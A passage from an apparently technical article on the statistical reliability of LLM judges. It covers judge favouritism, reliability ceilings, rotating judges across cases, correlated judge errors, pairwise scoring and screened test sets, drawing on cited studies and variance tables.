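The variance of the gap between two systems is twice this. Extra cases reduce every term except Vsj/J, because a judge's average favour towards a system is the same whether the judge has graded 30 of its answers or 3,000.

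A study of a single system can't tell general leniency from favouritism. Zhu and colleagues estimate judge variance separately for each system and find that it makes up over 94% of the variance in a single system's MT-Bench score from one judge. Their published average scores imply that about 60% of the judge variance is general leniency, which cancels when systems are compared, and about 40% is favouritism, which does not.

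Some of the favouritism is towards models from the judge's own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 pairwise judgments from four families of open-weight models. The usual measure of family preference had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers. They corrected for this by holding the answers fixed and comparing judges, and judges from all four families still favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

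### Why reliability has a ceiling

Reliability in this theory, the generalizability coefficient, is Vs divided by the sum of Vs and the error variance. With one judge and an unlimited number of cases, every error term except Vsj vanishes:

highest reliability with one judge = Vs / (Vs + Vsj)

In the essay example from Sanders, Theunissen and Baas, the published figures imply a Vs of about 5.4, and the rater's favouritism is 1.14. With a single rater, reliability therefore could not exceed about 0.83, however many essays each student wrote. In the Californian science assessment that Brennan analysed, the corresponding component was zero, so using one rater would not have limited reliability to a value below 1. Brennan found that tasks mattered far more than raters in that assessment, and that most published performance assessments gave similar results.

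The same formula gives the number of cases that one judge needs to reach a reliability of R:

cases needed = (Vsc + Vscj + Vw) / (Vs·(1 − R)/R − Vsj)

As R approaches the ceiling, the denominator approaches zero and the required number of cases grows without limit.

### Anand's measurements

The height of the ceiling depends on the data. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured it with about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Nine judges scored every answer three times on a general 0–5 quality scale. The test cases came from three public chat benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a set that Anand had screened for cases on which systems score differently. All four sets mainly test general answer quality, so the numbers do not carry over directly to safety judgments.

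For MT-Bench, Anand gives Vs = 0.044, Vsc = 0.286 and Vscj = 0.267. The reported reliabilities imply that Vsj is about 0.0293 and Vw about 0.10. With one score per judge and answer, these components give the following reliabilities:

| Test cases | 1 judge | 2 judges | 5 judges | 25 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
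| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Vsj is the smallest of the five components, about a tenth of Vsc. But with only one judge, adding cases doesn't reduce it, so the error variance can't fall below Vsj. Vsj accounts for more than half of the error variance at 30 cases and over 90% at 300.

Anand reports that with 30 cases, MT-Bench needs 25 judges to reach the conventional reliability threshold of 0.80. It needs that many partly because 30 cases are too few. Even an unlimited number of judges would reach only 0.82, because adding judges does not reduce Vsc. With 100 cases, four judges reach 0.80, which takes 400 scores per system instead of 750.

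The nine judges included three that few evaluators would choose: a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of one of the other judges, accessed through another provider. Anand therefore treats the six current models as the main panel and the full nine as a sensitivity check. In this table, the number of judges needed is calculated for 30 cases, with each judge scoring each answer three times.

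| Source of test cases | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed for 0.80 | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

A single judge cannot reach 0.80 on any of the four sets of cases when all nine judges are included, but can on three of them when only the six current judges are. Anand concludes that one current judge still cannot reach 0.80 on MT-Bench, but the 95% interval for that ceiling runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so this conclusion is quite uncertain. The Arena-Hard figures come from only 17 cases.

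Anand's best-known comparison of adding judges with adding cases comes from a separate run on MT-Bench, which used eight judges and the benchmark's own grading instructions and gave a ceiling of 0.798. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 took either two judges with 30 cases or one judge with 77. The second judge reduces the number of scores per system only from 77 to 60, but it also reduces the number of answers from 77 to 30, which matters more when the system is an expensive agent. Reaching 0.78 took either three judges with 30 cases or one judge with 209.

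With one judge, no number of cases would be enough to reach 0.80. Before Anand restricted the data to match another run, the estimated ceiling was 0.804, and 860 cases would have been enough. The restriction lowered this uncertain estimate by only 0.006, so Anand warns against relying on any case count near a ceiling. The count for 0.75 is more stable, but it is also specific to one benchmark, one set of instructions and one panel.

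The grading method also affects the ceiling. Using MT-Bench's own instructions raised it, and asking judges which of two answers was better nearly removed it.

### Error bars that leave out the judge

Evaluators often calculate an error bar by resampling the test cases. They draw many random sets from the cases they have, with repeats allowed, and measure how much the result varies. With one judge, the judge's favouritism affects every set in the same way, so the error bar does not include Vsj.

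Anand found that resampling gave half-widths of 0.34 to 0.49 points for the gap between two systems, but including the judge raised them to between 0.58 and 1.24 points. Resampling had understated the uncertainty by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. Those figures are for 30 cases, and the factor grows with the number of cases. With the MT-Bench components above, it is about 1.5 at 30 cases, 3.8 at 300 and 6.8 at 1,000.

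Anand calls the wider half-widths minimum detectable differences, but calculates them with a multiplier of 1.96. A difference would have to be 0.83 to 1.77 points, on a scale five points long, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Even with unlimited test cases, it would have to be 0.57 to 1.56 points.

One of Anand's checks found few false positives, but it did not test how often a judge would declare a winner between two different systems that a wider panel would rate equal. For twelve systems, Anand collected extra sets of answers from the same configuration, so that the true difference between the sets was zero. The usual one-judge procedure found a difference in only 2.5% of these comparisons, below the nominal 5%. Anand concludes that false positives are under control and that the problem is low power. However, a judge favours a system's second set of answers as much as its first,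 so favouritism cancels in these comparisons.

Other reliability statistics from a single-judge run have the same limitation. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-point checklists, with the correct verdicts known in advance. The judge got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20, a standard coefficient for how consistently the parts of a test rank the things tested, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68. A run with one judge and one prompt has no variation between judges to measure, so estimating Vsj requires at least a second judge, and checking whether the judge is right requires correct labels.

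### Splitting a budget of judge calls

Suppose that every judge scores every case once and that only judge calls cost money. A budget of N calls then fixes the product n·J. The last two terms of the error variance depend only on that product, so the best split is the one that minimises Vsc/n + Vsj/J. This happens when the two terms are equal:

J = √(N × Vsj/Vsc) and n = √(N × Vsc/Vsj)

With independent scoring noise, the best number of scores per case did not depend on the budget. When scorer errors do not average out over more cases, a budget ten times as large should pay for about three times as many cases and judges.

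Anand searched for the best whole-number splits at three budgets. For MT-Bench they were 30 cases with four judges at 120 calls, 60 cases with six judges at 360, and 108 cases with ten judges at 1,080. Applying the formula to the nine-judge components gives nearly the same splits. The table compares the best splits with having a single judge score a new case on every call. The last two columns give the smallest difference between two systems, in points on the 0–5 scale, that the test would detect 80% of the time.

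| Judge calls per system | Best split | Detectable with best split | Detectable with one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 cases × 4 judges | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 360 | 60 cases × 6 judges | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 1,080 | 108 cases × 10 judges | 0.30 | 0.68 |

With one judge, nine times the budget reduces the detectable difference by only 7%. With the best split at each budget, the reduction is 45%, still less than the 67% expected if all errors were independent. At every budget, the best design had each judge score each answer once, because a repeat reduces only the scoring noise and costs as much as a call that also reduces another source of error.

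For the screened set, the best number of judges was even higher, at six, ten and eighteen for the same three budgets. Anand had only nine judges, so the results for the largest designs depend on finding more judges like them, with preferences independent of theirs. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the system's answers. Including it would favor fewer cases and more judges. Anand considers only designs in which every judge grades every case. Dividing the cases among the judges would reduce the error further for the same number of calls, if extra answers are cheap.

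### How the ceiling depends on the systems and judges

The algebra prevents one judge from reaching a reliability of 1 whenever Vsj is above zero. But an evaluator can raise or lower this ceiling by changing the group of systems or judges, because Vs and Vsj are specific to the systems and judges used.

Leaving out one unsuitable judge can make a large difference. Anand's ceiling for MT-Bench rises from 0.600 to 0.649 without the older model, and to 0.691 without the weak model.

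The choice of systems matters as much. Anand's 42 systems included the same model under different prompts, and on MT-Bench those prompts accounted for 56% of the variance between systems. When Anand measured how well the test distinguishes models rather than combinations of model and prompt, the nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404. Among ten leading models, differences between systems made up only 2.8% of the variance in MT-Bench scores. A single judge put adjacent systems in the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and three judges were only slightly more accurate.

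Detectable differences avoid part of this problem because their formula does not contain Vs. They are also easier to estimate, since Anand's 95% intervals for them are within about 7% of the estimate, while the uncertainty in Vs is larger than Vs itself. A company choosing between two assistants should therefore pay more attention to Vsj in points than to a reliability ceiling calculated from someone else's collection of systems.

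Human graders face the same limit. Anand compared LLM judges with people on SummEval, a set of summaries from 16 systems, rated by three experts and five crowd workers. The system-by-rater component was 0.07 to 0.13 times Vs for the LLM judges, 0.34 times Vs for the experts and 0.67 times Vs for the crowd workers. These ratios imply single-rater ceilings of about 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6, respectively. Anand cautions that the comparison covers only one quality on one old summarisation task and may make the LLM judges look better than they are.

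Sometimes a judge's favouritism is too small to change how systems rank. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, five other judges regraded the answers that the main judge had scored. Stricter judges lowered the pass rates, but the order of the systems was stable under every judge. On MindEval, a test of mental-health support, four of the five judges used by Zhu and colleagues also ranked the five systems identically, whereas on MT-Bench three different systems came first depending on the judge. The systems on MindEval were further apart relative to the judges' favouritism, so these cases fit the formula.

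A high ceiling does not prove that the judges are right. If all the judges reward long answers, that preference raises Vs and makes the scores look more reliable. On SummEval, going from ten cases and one judge to 50 cases and nine judges raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but agreement with the experts' ranking, measured by rank correlation, rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Judges as a random sample or a chosen instrument

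Anand's error bars treat the judges as a random sample from a larger population of possible judges. Critics point out that evaluators pick a model, write its instructions and use it as an instrument, rather than drawing judges at random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* models judges as fixed, on the grounds that evaluators choose them "with intent" and generally do not want to generalise to a population of models.

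If the judge is fixed, the goal is to estimate the average score that this judge would give each system over all cases. The judge's favouritism then no longer counts as error, and Vsj moves from the error variance to the variance between systems. With one judge and 30 MT-Bench cases, the components above give a reliability of 0.77 instead of 0.46. The ceiling also disappears, so adding enough cases can bring reliability as close to 1 as desired.

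*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for researchers who grade language learners, shows the same shift in simulated data. Treating the models as fixed raises the coefficient for three models and four prompt wordings from 0.93 to 0.98. Kishore considers either choice legitimate, but the higher figure supports claims only about the judgments of those three models, not those of capable models in general.

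The fixed view is common in practice. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) defines a judge as an exact combination of model version, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, parser and serving software, and limits its tests to the combinations it names. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, publishes each calibrated judge's average offset so that users can correct for it. Users would first need to calibrate any other judge, and correcting for an average offset doesn't remove a judge's favouritism towards particular systems.

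Zhu and colleagues treat a panel of judges as fixed and estimate the panel's average score. An evaluator who uses only some of the panel still has judge error, but it shrinks faster than in the random model as judges are added. If Ktot is the size of the panel and K is the number of judges used, the variance from the random model is multiplied by (Ktot − K)/(Ktot − 1). Using three of five judges halves the variance, and using all five reduces it to zero. Any bias that the five judges share remains in the panel's average.

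*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, takes a position between these views. It estimates each grader's leniency individually but assumes that the leniencies of all automated graders come from one distribution, and those of all human graders from another. This makes the estimates more stable for graders with few scores. A separate model adds a term for each pairing of grader and system, which captures favouritism. The model that generalises to new graders covers only leniency, which cancels when systems are compared, so it doesn't supply the missing part of the error bar for the difference between two systems' scores.

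The random view also has a practical weakness, because dividing Vsj by the number of judges assumes that their preferences are independent. Anand's six current judges come from only two companies, and related models may well share preferences. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), assuming independence mispredicted the accuracy of majority votes by a median of 8 to 9 percentage points for juries of similar judges, while a formula that allowed for correlated errors was off by less than one point.

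Anand tested the division by randomly grouping the judges into teams of two or three, and found that the teams' favouritism had almost exactly the predicted variance. But random grouping gives that result on average for any fixed set of numbers, including the preferences of closely related judges. The test therefore provides little evidence about judges from a third company.

Small panels also give poor estimates. In Kishore's simulated example, the estimated variance in leniency among three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

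Whether to treat the judge as fixed should depend on the claim being made. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the US standards agency's statistical guidance for AI evaluation, likewise ties the method for handling test cases to the evaluator's goals. A team that runs the same judge on every new version of its product, to see whether the failure rate under that judge has changed, can treat the judge as fixed. If the team publicly claims that one system is safer than another, the error bar should include differences between judges, even when the population of judges is hard to define. Few readers would accept the claim if an equally reasonable judge would have reversed the result.

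The company with assistants A and B measured a four-point gap between them, with a standard error of 1.3 points. If the judge is fixed, the 95% interval is 4 ± 2.5 points, and the company can say that this judge finds fewer failures in B.

Now suppose the bias for or against a given system varies between judges with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. This adds 2 × 1.5² = 4.5 to the variance of the gap. The standard error rises to 2.5 points and the interval to 4 ± 4.9, which includes zero. Even with unlimited requests, the interval would be 4 ± 4.2 and still include zero. If three independent judges had graded the original 400 requests and found the same gap, the interval would be no wider than 4 ± 3.5, which is narrow enough to conclude that judges of this kind generally rate B as safer.

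## Panels of judges and better scoring protocols

Having three judges grade every reply would triple the company's bill for verdicts. The company could get much of the same protection at no extra cost by dividing its 400 requests among several judges and having each judge grade both assistants' replies to its share, which would keep the total at 800 verdicts. Giving the judge better instructions or asking it to compare two answers instead of rating one also costs little.

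### All judges, a random judge or judges in rotation

Zhu and colleagues compare three ways of spending the same number of calls on a panel of K judges. For one system, they write each score as

score = panel average + case + answer + judge offset + residual

The panel average is the mean score the panel would give the system in the long run. A judge's offset is that judge's average for the system minus the panel's, so the offsets sum to zero. Each system has its own set of offsets, so they include favouritism as well as general leniency. The residual contains scoring noise and any tendency of a judge to be harsher on particular cases or answers.

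Let Va be the variance between answers to the same case, Vj the variance of the offsets and Vr the residual variance. If an evaluator makes B judge calls on each of n fixed cases, the error variance is

- (K·Va + Vr) / (n·B) if all K judges grade every answer
- (Va + Vj + Vr) / (n·B) if a randomly chosen judge grades each answer
- (Va + Vr) / (n·B) if the judges take turns

When all K judges grade every answer, their offsets cancel, but B calls cover only B/K answers, so the randomness in the answers averages out more slowly. Assigning a random judge to each answer covers B different answers, but some judges grade more than their share by chance, and their offsets add noise. Rotating the judges gives each one the same number of answers, so the offsets cancel and every call still goes to a new answer. Zhu and colleagues call this method CyclicJudge.

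Rotation works even with one call per case, because the judges can take turns across the cases. The evaluator should shuffle the cases first, or one judge might receive all the coding questions. If the number of calls isn't a multiple of K, a few offsets don't cancel, but their effect is negligible in a test of normal size.

The table gives the components for the five systems in the study. The last column, Vj / (Va + Vj + Vr), is the share of error variance that rotation removes compared with random assignment.

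| Benchmark and system | Cases | Answers (Va) | Judges (Vj) | Residual (Vr) | Removed by rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Qwen | 1.530 | 0.266 | 0.947 | 1.486 | 35% |
| MT-Bench, Llama | 0.882 | 0.238 | 0.503 | 1.130 | 27% |
| MT-Bench, GPT | 0.634 | 0.076 | 0.339 | 0.564 | 35% |
| MT-Bench, Gemini | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.435 | 0.661 | 40% |
| MT-Bench, Claude | 0.393 | 0.000 | 0.427 | 0.830 | 34% |
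| MindEval, Qwen | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.523 | 0.159 | 67% |
| MindEval, Llama | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.280 | 0.069 | 76% |
| MindEval, GPT | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.132 | 0.207 | 34% |
| MindEval, Gemini | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.150 | 0.103 | 56% |
| MindEval, Claude | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.155 | 0.061 | 71% |

When the researchers resampled their MT-Bench scores at five calls per question, the variance fell by the predicted 27% to 40%. This range applies if the 80 questions are the full set of interest. If they are a sample from a larger population, the variance between questions also counts, and the variance components imply a reduction of only 8% to 14% for a single system's score.

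Most of the benefit comes from using several judges at all. For Qwen on MT-Bench, with one answer per question and one judge scoring everything, the judge contributes 0.947 of the 0.988 error variance. Assigning judges at random would cut that contribution to 0.947/80, or 0.012, and rotating them would remove the rest.

Rankings show the same pattern. The next table gives the share of resampled evaluations in which the top-ranked system differed from the full panel's choice.

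| Assignment | MT-Bench, 5 calls per question | MT-Bench, 50 calls | MindEval, 5 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% | about 50% | 20% |
| A random judge each time | 33% | 6.7% | 0% |
| All five judges | 27% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Judges in rotation | 20% | 0.2% | 0% |

The MT-Bench test is demanding because the panel put Gemini only 0.03 points ahead of GPT on a ten-point scale. Few evaluators would care which came first, but a single judge still got the order wrong about half the time, even with ten times as many calls.

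Rotating judges would help the company too. Its interval of 4 ± 4.9 points was for a single judge, with favouritism assumed to vary between judges by 1.5 points. If five independent judges split the requests, scoring 80 each, and again found a four-point gap, the interval would be 4 ± 3.2 points, which excludes zero.

The components from Anand's study also favour rotating judges across cases over having each judge grade every case. With 120 calls per system on MT-Bench, four judges grading the same 30 questions can detect a difference of 0.56 points. Four judges taking turns on 120 questions can detect a difference of 0.45 points, and nine taking turns can detect 0.37. Adding a judge to a rotation doesn't reduce the number of cases, so the only extra work is setting the judge up.

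These comparisons assume that extra answers are free. Suppose instead that each new case, including its answer, costs as much as c scores. Under the model of Zhu and colleagues, having all K judges grade every answer is the better use of money if

c > K × (variance between cases + Va) / Vr

With five judges, this threshold is between 2.4 and 6.3 times the cost of one score for the systems on MT-Bench. A chat reply usually costs less than that, so rotation is best. For the agent runs considered earlier, which cost 50 times as much as a score, every judge should grade every transcript.

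Rotation cannot remove a bias that the whole panel shares, or the difference between the panel's average and that of a wider population of judges. If a judge is harsher on some cases than on others, rotation cancels only that judge's average offset. The remaining variation averages out over many cases, as noise does.

A judge's offset can change from one test to another, so an evaluator can't measure it once and subtract it on every later test. Gemini, for example, was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval.

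Equal turns may also be wasteful if the judges' prices differ widely, a case that Zhu and colleagues leave to future work. One simple remedy is to give the expensive judge fewer randomly chosen cases, calculate each judge's average separately, and weight the averages equally. The offsets still cancel, but the average from the judge with fewer cases is noisier.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

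The calculation for the company assumed that the judges' preferences are independent. If their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then J judges are worth only

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. As J grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so no number of additional judges with a correlation of 0.4 can be worth more than 2.5 independent ones. If the company's five judges were worth only two, its interval would be 4 ± 3.9 points and barely exclude zero.

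*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine judge models from seven families. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. 100 people had labelled each pair, and a verdict counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes, and the first five supplied 90% of that. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

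Some of the correlation comes from ambiguous items. By the same formula, ten human labels drawn independently for each item would count as only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset, because people who hold a minority view on an ambiguous item all count as wrong. But the judges' errors were much more strongly correlated than the human labels' errors. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes.

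Majority voting by the panel did no better than the best single judge. The panel scored 72.0% on the main dataset, where the best judge scored 71.8%, and it scored 6.5 and 2.5 points lower than the best judge on two others. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating their error rates from the pattern of votes. At best, these methods recovered 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation between the judges' errors. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised that correlation to 0.46.

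An evaluator needs human labels to know which judge is best, so a panel can still be the safer choice when there are no labels. Kohli points out that earlier work in favour of panels compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one.

The size of the discount depends on what the panel is supposed to estimate. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 recent models the same kind of task and calculated three effective sizes. The first was Kohli's measure. The second was the number of randomly drawn human labels that would come as close to the full distribution of human opinion as the panel's votes do. The third was the number of human labels that would vary as much as the panel's votes in their deviations from that distribution. A separate panel of 32 judged whether online comments were toxic, the task closest to a safety evaluation.

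| What the 32 judges are worth | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes on the majority label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Human labels, by closeness to human opinion | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Human labels, by variety of deviations | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The first three columns are language-inference datasets. The researchers projected that an unlimited supply of similar judges would raise the values in the second row to only 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66. For toxicity, asking two people would have come closer to the spread of human opinion than asking 32 models.

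Adding a judge that makes unusual errors can increase the variety of a panel's errors while moving its average further from human opinion. Li and colleagues found many cases of this in small panels. Evaluators should therefore check the panel's average against human labels where possible, rather than rely on how much the judges differ.

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different companies reduces the correlation between them. In Kohli's data, pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, but the three most similar pairs were all from different families. When Li and colleagues compared random nine-judge panels with panels that had at most one judge per family, the extra variety was worth at most 0.11 of a human label.

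Anand found a larger family effect. Five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, after Anand adjusted for how much of the scale each judge used. If this is a ratio of variances, six judges from one family are worth about 1.6 independent judges, and three from each of two families are worth about 2.9. Yet mixing families did not reduce the number of judges Anand's design required. The results may conflict because the studies measured different things. Kohli, like Li and colleagues, studied errors on individual items, whereas Anand studied how judges score competing systems. Errors that judges make equally for every system cancel in a comparison, so the item-level studies may overstate the problem for an evaluator who only wants to rank systems.

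Adding the same model to a panel through several providers is almost useless. In Anand's panel, two copies of the same judge disagreed about systems only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different current models did. An evaluator can still average a panel's scores into a single reported score without losing anything.

Replacing near-duplicate judges seems to work better than adding more judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The best swaps raised the variety measure by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. These weaker judges helped because the strongest ones were making the same mistakes. The researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

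*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) applies the same idea to spending. Under its rule, a judge is worth keeping only if its verdicts add enough information to those already collected to justify the price of the call. Two models with different names can therefore be redundant, because one's verdicts may add little to the other's.

A single bad judge can also skew a panel's average. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety in chatbots, argues against averaging when one judge is an outlier on the dangerous cases. It cites an earlier study of psychosis safety in which chance-corrected agreement with clinicians was 0.75 for the best single judge and 0.74 for the panel, which needed several times as many model calls.

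### Scoring instructions and pairwise comparison

Changing the judges' instructions can improve reliability more than adding judges. Anand scored answers to MT-Bench questions with a general 0–5 quality scale, then with the benchmark's own protocol, which uses a different template, a 1–10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. The fairest comparison uses the 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges common to both runs. The benchmark's protocol reduced the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.80 with 30 questions from 18 to 3, and raised the one-judge ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798.

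Most of this gain came from spreading the systems' scores further apart. The published figures imply that the variance between systems about doubled, while the error variance fell by only about a sixth. The smallest difference the test would detect 80% of the time fell only from 0.87 to 0.80 points on a common 0–5 scale. The wider spread is still useful if it reflects real differences in quality, which is plausible when reference answers help a judge recognise wrong solutions. Anand changed the template, scale and reference answers together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

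The change needs no extra calls, so Anand describes it as free. But the prompts were longer, and one judge returned so many empty answers that Anand had to drop that judge.

Asking judges which of two answers is better changes the results more. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 test cases. Each judge made every comparison twice in each answer order. Differences between systems accounted for 36% of the variance, and the one-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1. That estimate is based on only 11 systems with complete data. Without the oldest models, the ceiling was still 0.954 to 0.974.

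A single judge can miss small differences between systems, despite the high ceiling. The systems' win rates against the baseline ranged from 10% to 87%, so most of them were easy to rank. Anand estimated that the judges' favouritism had a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points, which is small compared with that range. But even with unlimited cases, two systems' win rates would have to differ by about 13 points for one judge to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 cases, they would have to differ by about 27 points. These numbers are rough because the estimate of favouritism is based on only four judges.

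Pairwise comparison also introduces position bias. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. If every system appears first against the same baseline, this average advantage cancels when the systems are compared. But the advantage varied across systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, and that variation does not cancel. Showing every pair in both orders removes the bias but doubles the number of calls. Showing half the cases in each order removes most of the bias without extra calls, by the same logic as rotating judges.

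When a judge scores several answers in one conversation, earlier answers can affect later scores. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) recommends putting the answers in random order and using a statistical model that accounts for this dependence. For rankings, balancing how often each answer follows each of the others can improve precision at almost no cost.

A pairwise test works for the company's choice between A and B, but it can't show whether either assistant fails on fewer than 5% of requests, because a judge may prefer the less harmful of two replies when both are unacceptable. To check a safety threshold, the evaluator still needs to have each answer judged on its own.

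### Repeated scores, added criteria and stronger judges

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested several cheap improvements on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. Each example has one correct answer and three inferior ones. A judge rates all four from 1 to 10 and succeeds only if the correct answer gets the highest score outright.

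They averaged eight scores per answer, added a one-sentence criterion for each category of example, and tried sending uncertain answers to a stronger model. In the criterion for safety examples, they told the judge to focus on whether the answer refuses harmful requests and avoids dangerous information. Costs are relative to one GPT-5.4 score per answer.

| Judge and method | All examples | Safety examples | Relative cost |
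|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7% | 87.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one score, criterion | 74.7% | 90.6% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores | 81.5% | 92.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores, criterion | 83.6% | 93.2% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores | 79.2% | 92.8% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores, criterion | 81.5% | 94.9% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight scores, criterion | 85.8% | 94.0% | 1.3 |
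| Mini, with extra GPT-5.4 scores where uncertain | 74.9% | not given | 1.6 |
| Weighted blend of mini and GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | not given | 6.1 |

Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because the evaluator requests them in a single call and pays for the prompt once. Small models gained the most from repetition, and the best result came from a small model with a criterion. This fits the rule that the best judge to call repeatedly is the one whose price multiplied by noise is lowest. Most of the improvement came from the first few scores. Two scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 77.3%, and three raised it to 78.4%.

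Sending uncertain answers to the stronger model was a poor use of money. The small model's scores varied only slightly more on examples that it got wrong, so their spread was a weak guide to its errors. Moving some of the four answers to the stronger judge also rarely changed which one ranked first. The blend reached 83.2% on the data used to tune it, but on new examples it did worse than eight GPT-5.4 scores, which cost less. Showing the judge a scored example helped by one or two points with single scores and made no clear difference with eight.

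The gains from scoring each answer repeatedly don't carry over directly to a failure rate averaged over many cases. RewardBench 2 counts ties as errors, and averaging eight scores reduced ties from 20.4% to 4.5% of examples. If these are ties for first place, the share of examples on which GPT-5.4 preferred a wrong answer rose from 7.9% to 14.0%, because the judge picked a winner on many examples it had previously tied. Breaking ties is valuable when a judge has to choose one answer or decide whether to block it. When the evaluator averages over hundreds of cases, the extra cases reduce the same noise that repeated scoring does.

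The added criterion differs in that it can change which answers the judge prefers. Lail and Markham found that it left the spread of repeated scores almost unchanged but separated good answers from bad ones more clearly. It raised accuracy by about two points even with eight scores, and it cost very little. With a single score, the gain on safety examples was 3.3 points, but each accuracy figure had a margin of error of about three points.

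They also found that a judge is not fully consistent even at a temperature of zero, probably because of small numerical differences in how the hardware runs the model. Averaging eight scores at that setting raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%. An evaluator should measure this noise instead of assuming that there is none.

The researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may itself reduce noise, so the benefit for reasoning judges could be smaller.

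### Test cases chosen to separate systems

An evaluator can also spend money on finding better test cases. Educational testers have long discarded questions that everyone passes or everyone fails, because they add nothing to a comparison. Anand did the same for the screened set mentioned earlier, starting with 71 candidates written to expose differences between systems. They included false premises, unsafe but plausible requests, and conflicting constraints. Five systems answered each candidate, and a judge from outside the main panel scored every answer twice. Anand kept the 38 candidates on which the variance between systems was at least 1.0 on the 0–5 scale, and used 30 of them in the main study.

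The variance between systems was 0.456, ten times the 0.044 on MT-Bench. The errors also grew. The system-by-case variance rose from 0.286 to 0.474, and the published ceilings imply that the variance from judges' favouritism rose about fivefold. Cases on which systems behave differently also give judges more to disagree about. Overall, the one-judge ceiling rose from 0.600 to 0.746, and the smallest detectable difference shrank by about a third relative to the spread of the systems. Arena-Hard, which Anand had not screened, did slightly better on both measures.

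Anand's checks suggest that screening did not produce this result by selecting cases that suited one judge's taste. The screening judge was an OpenAI model, but the improvement over MT-Bench was larger with Anthropic judges than with OpenAI ones. Cases that separated one random half of the systems also tended to separate the other half, with a rank correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for MT-Bench. The screened set was also less open to a bias towards long answers. Length and score were almost uncorrelated on it, perhaps because many cases limited the length or format, while the correlation on the public benchmarks was 0.21 to 0.25.

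The advantage disappeared among similar systems. For ten leading models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% of the variance on the screened set, less than on MT-Bench and well below the 15.7% on Arena-Hard. An evaluator comparing two versions of one assistant should therefore screen with systems of about the same quality as those versions, then test on different systems or new answers.

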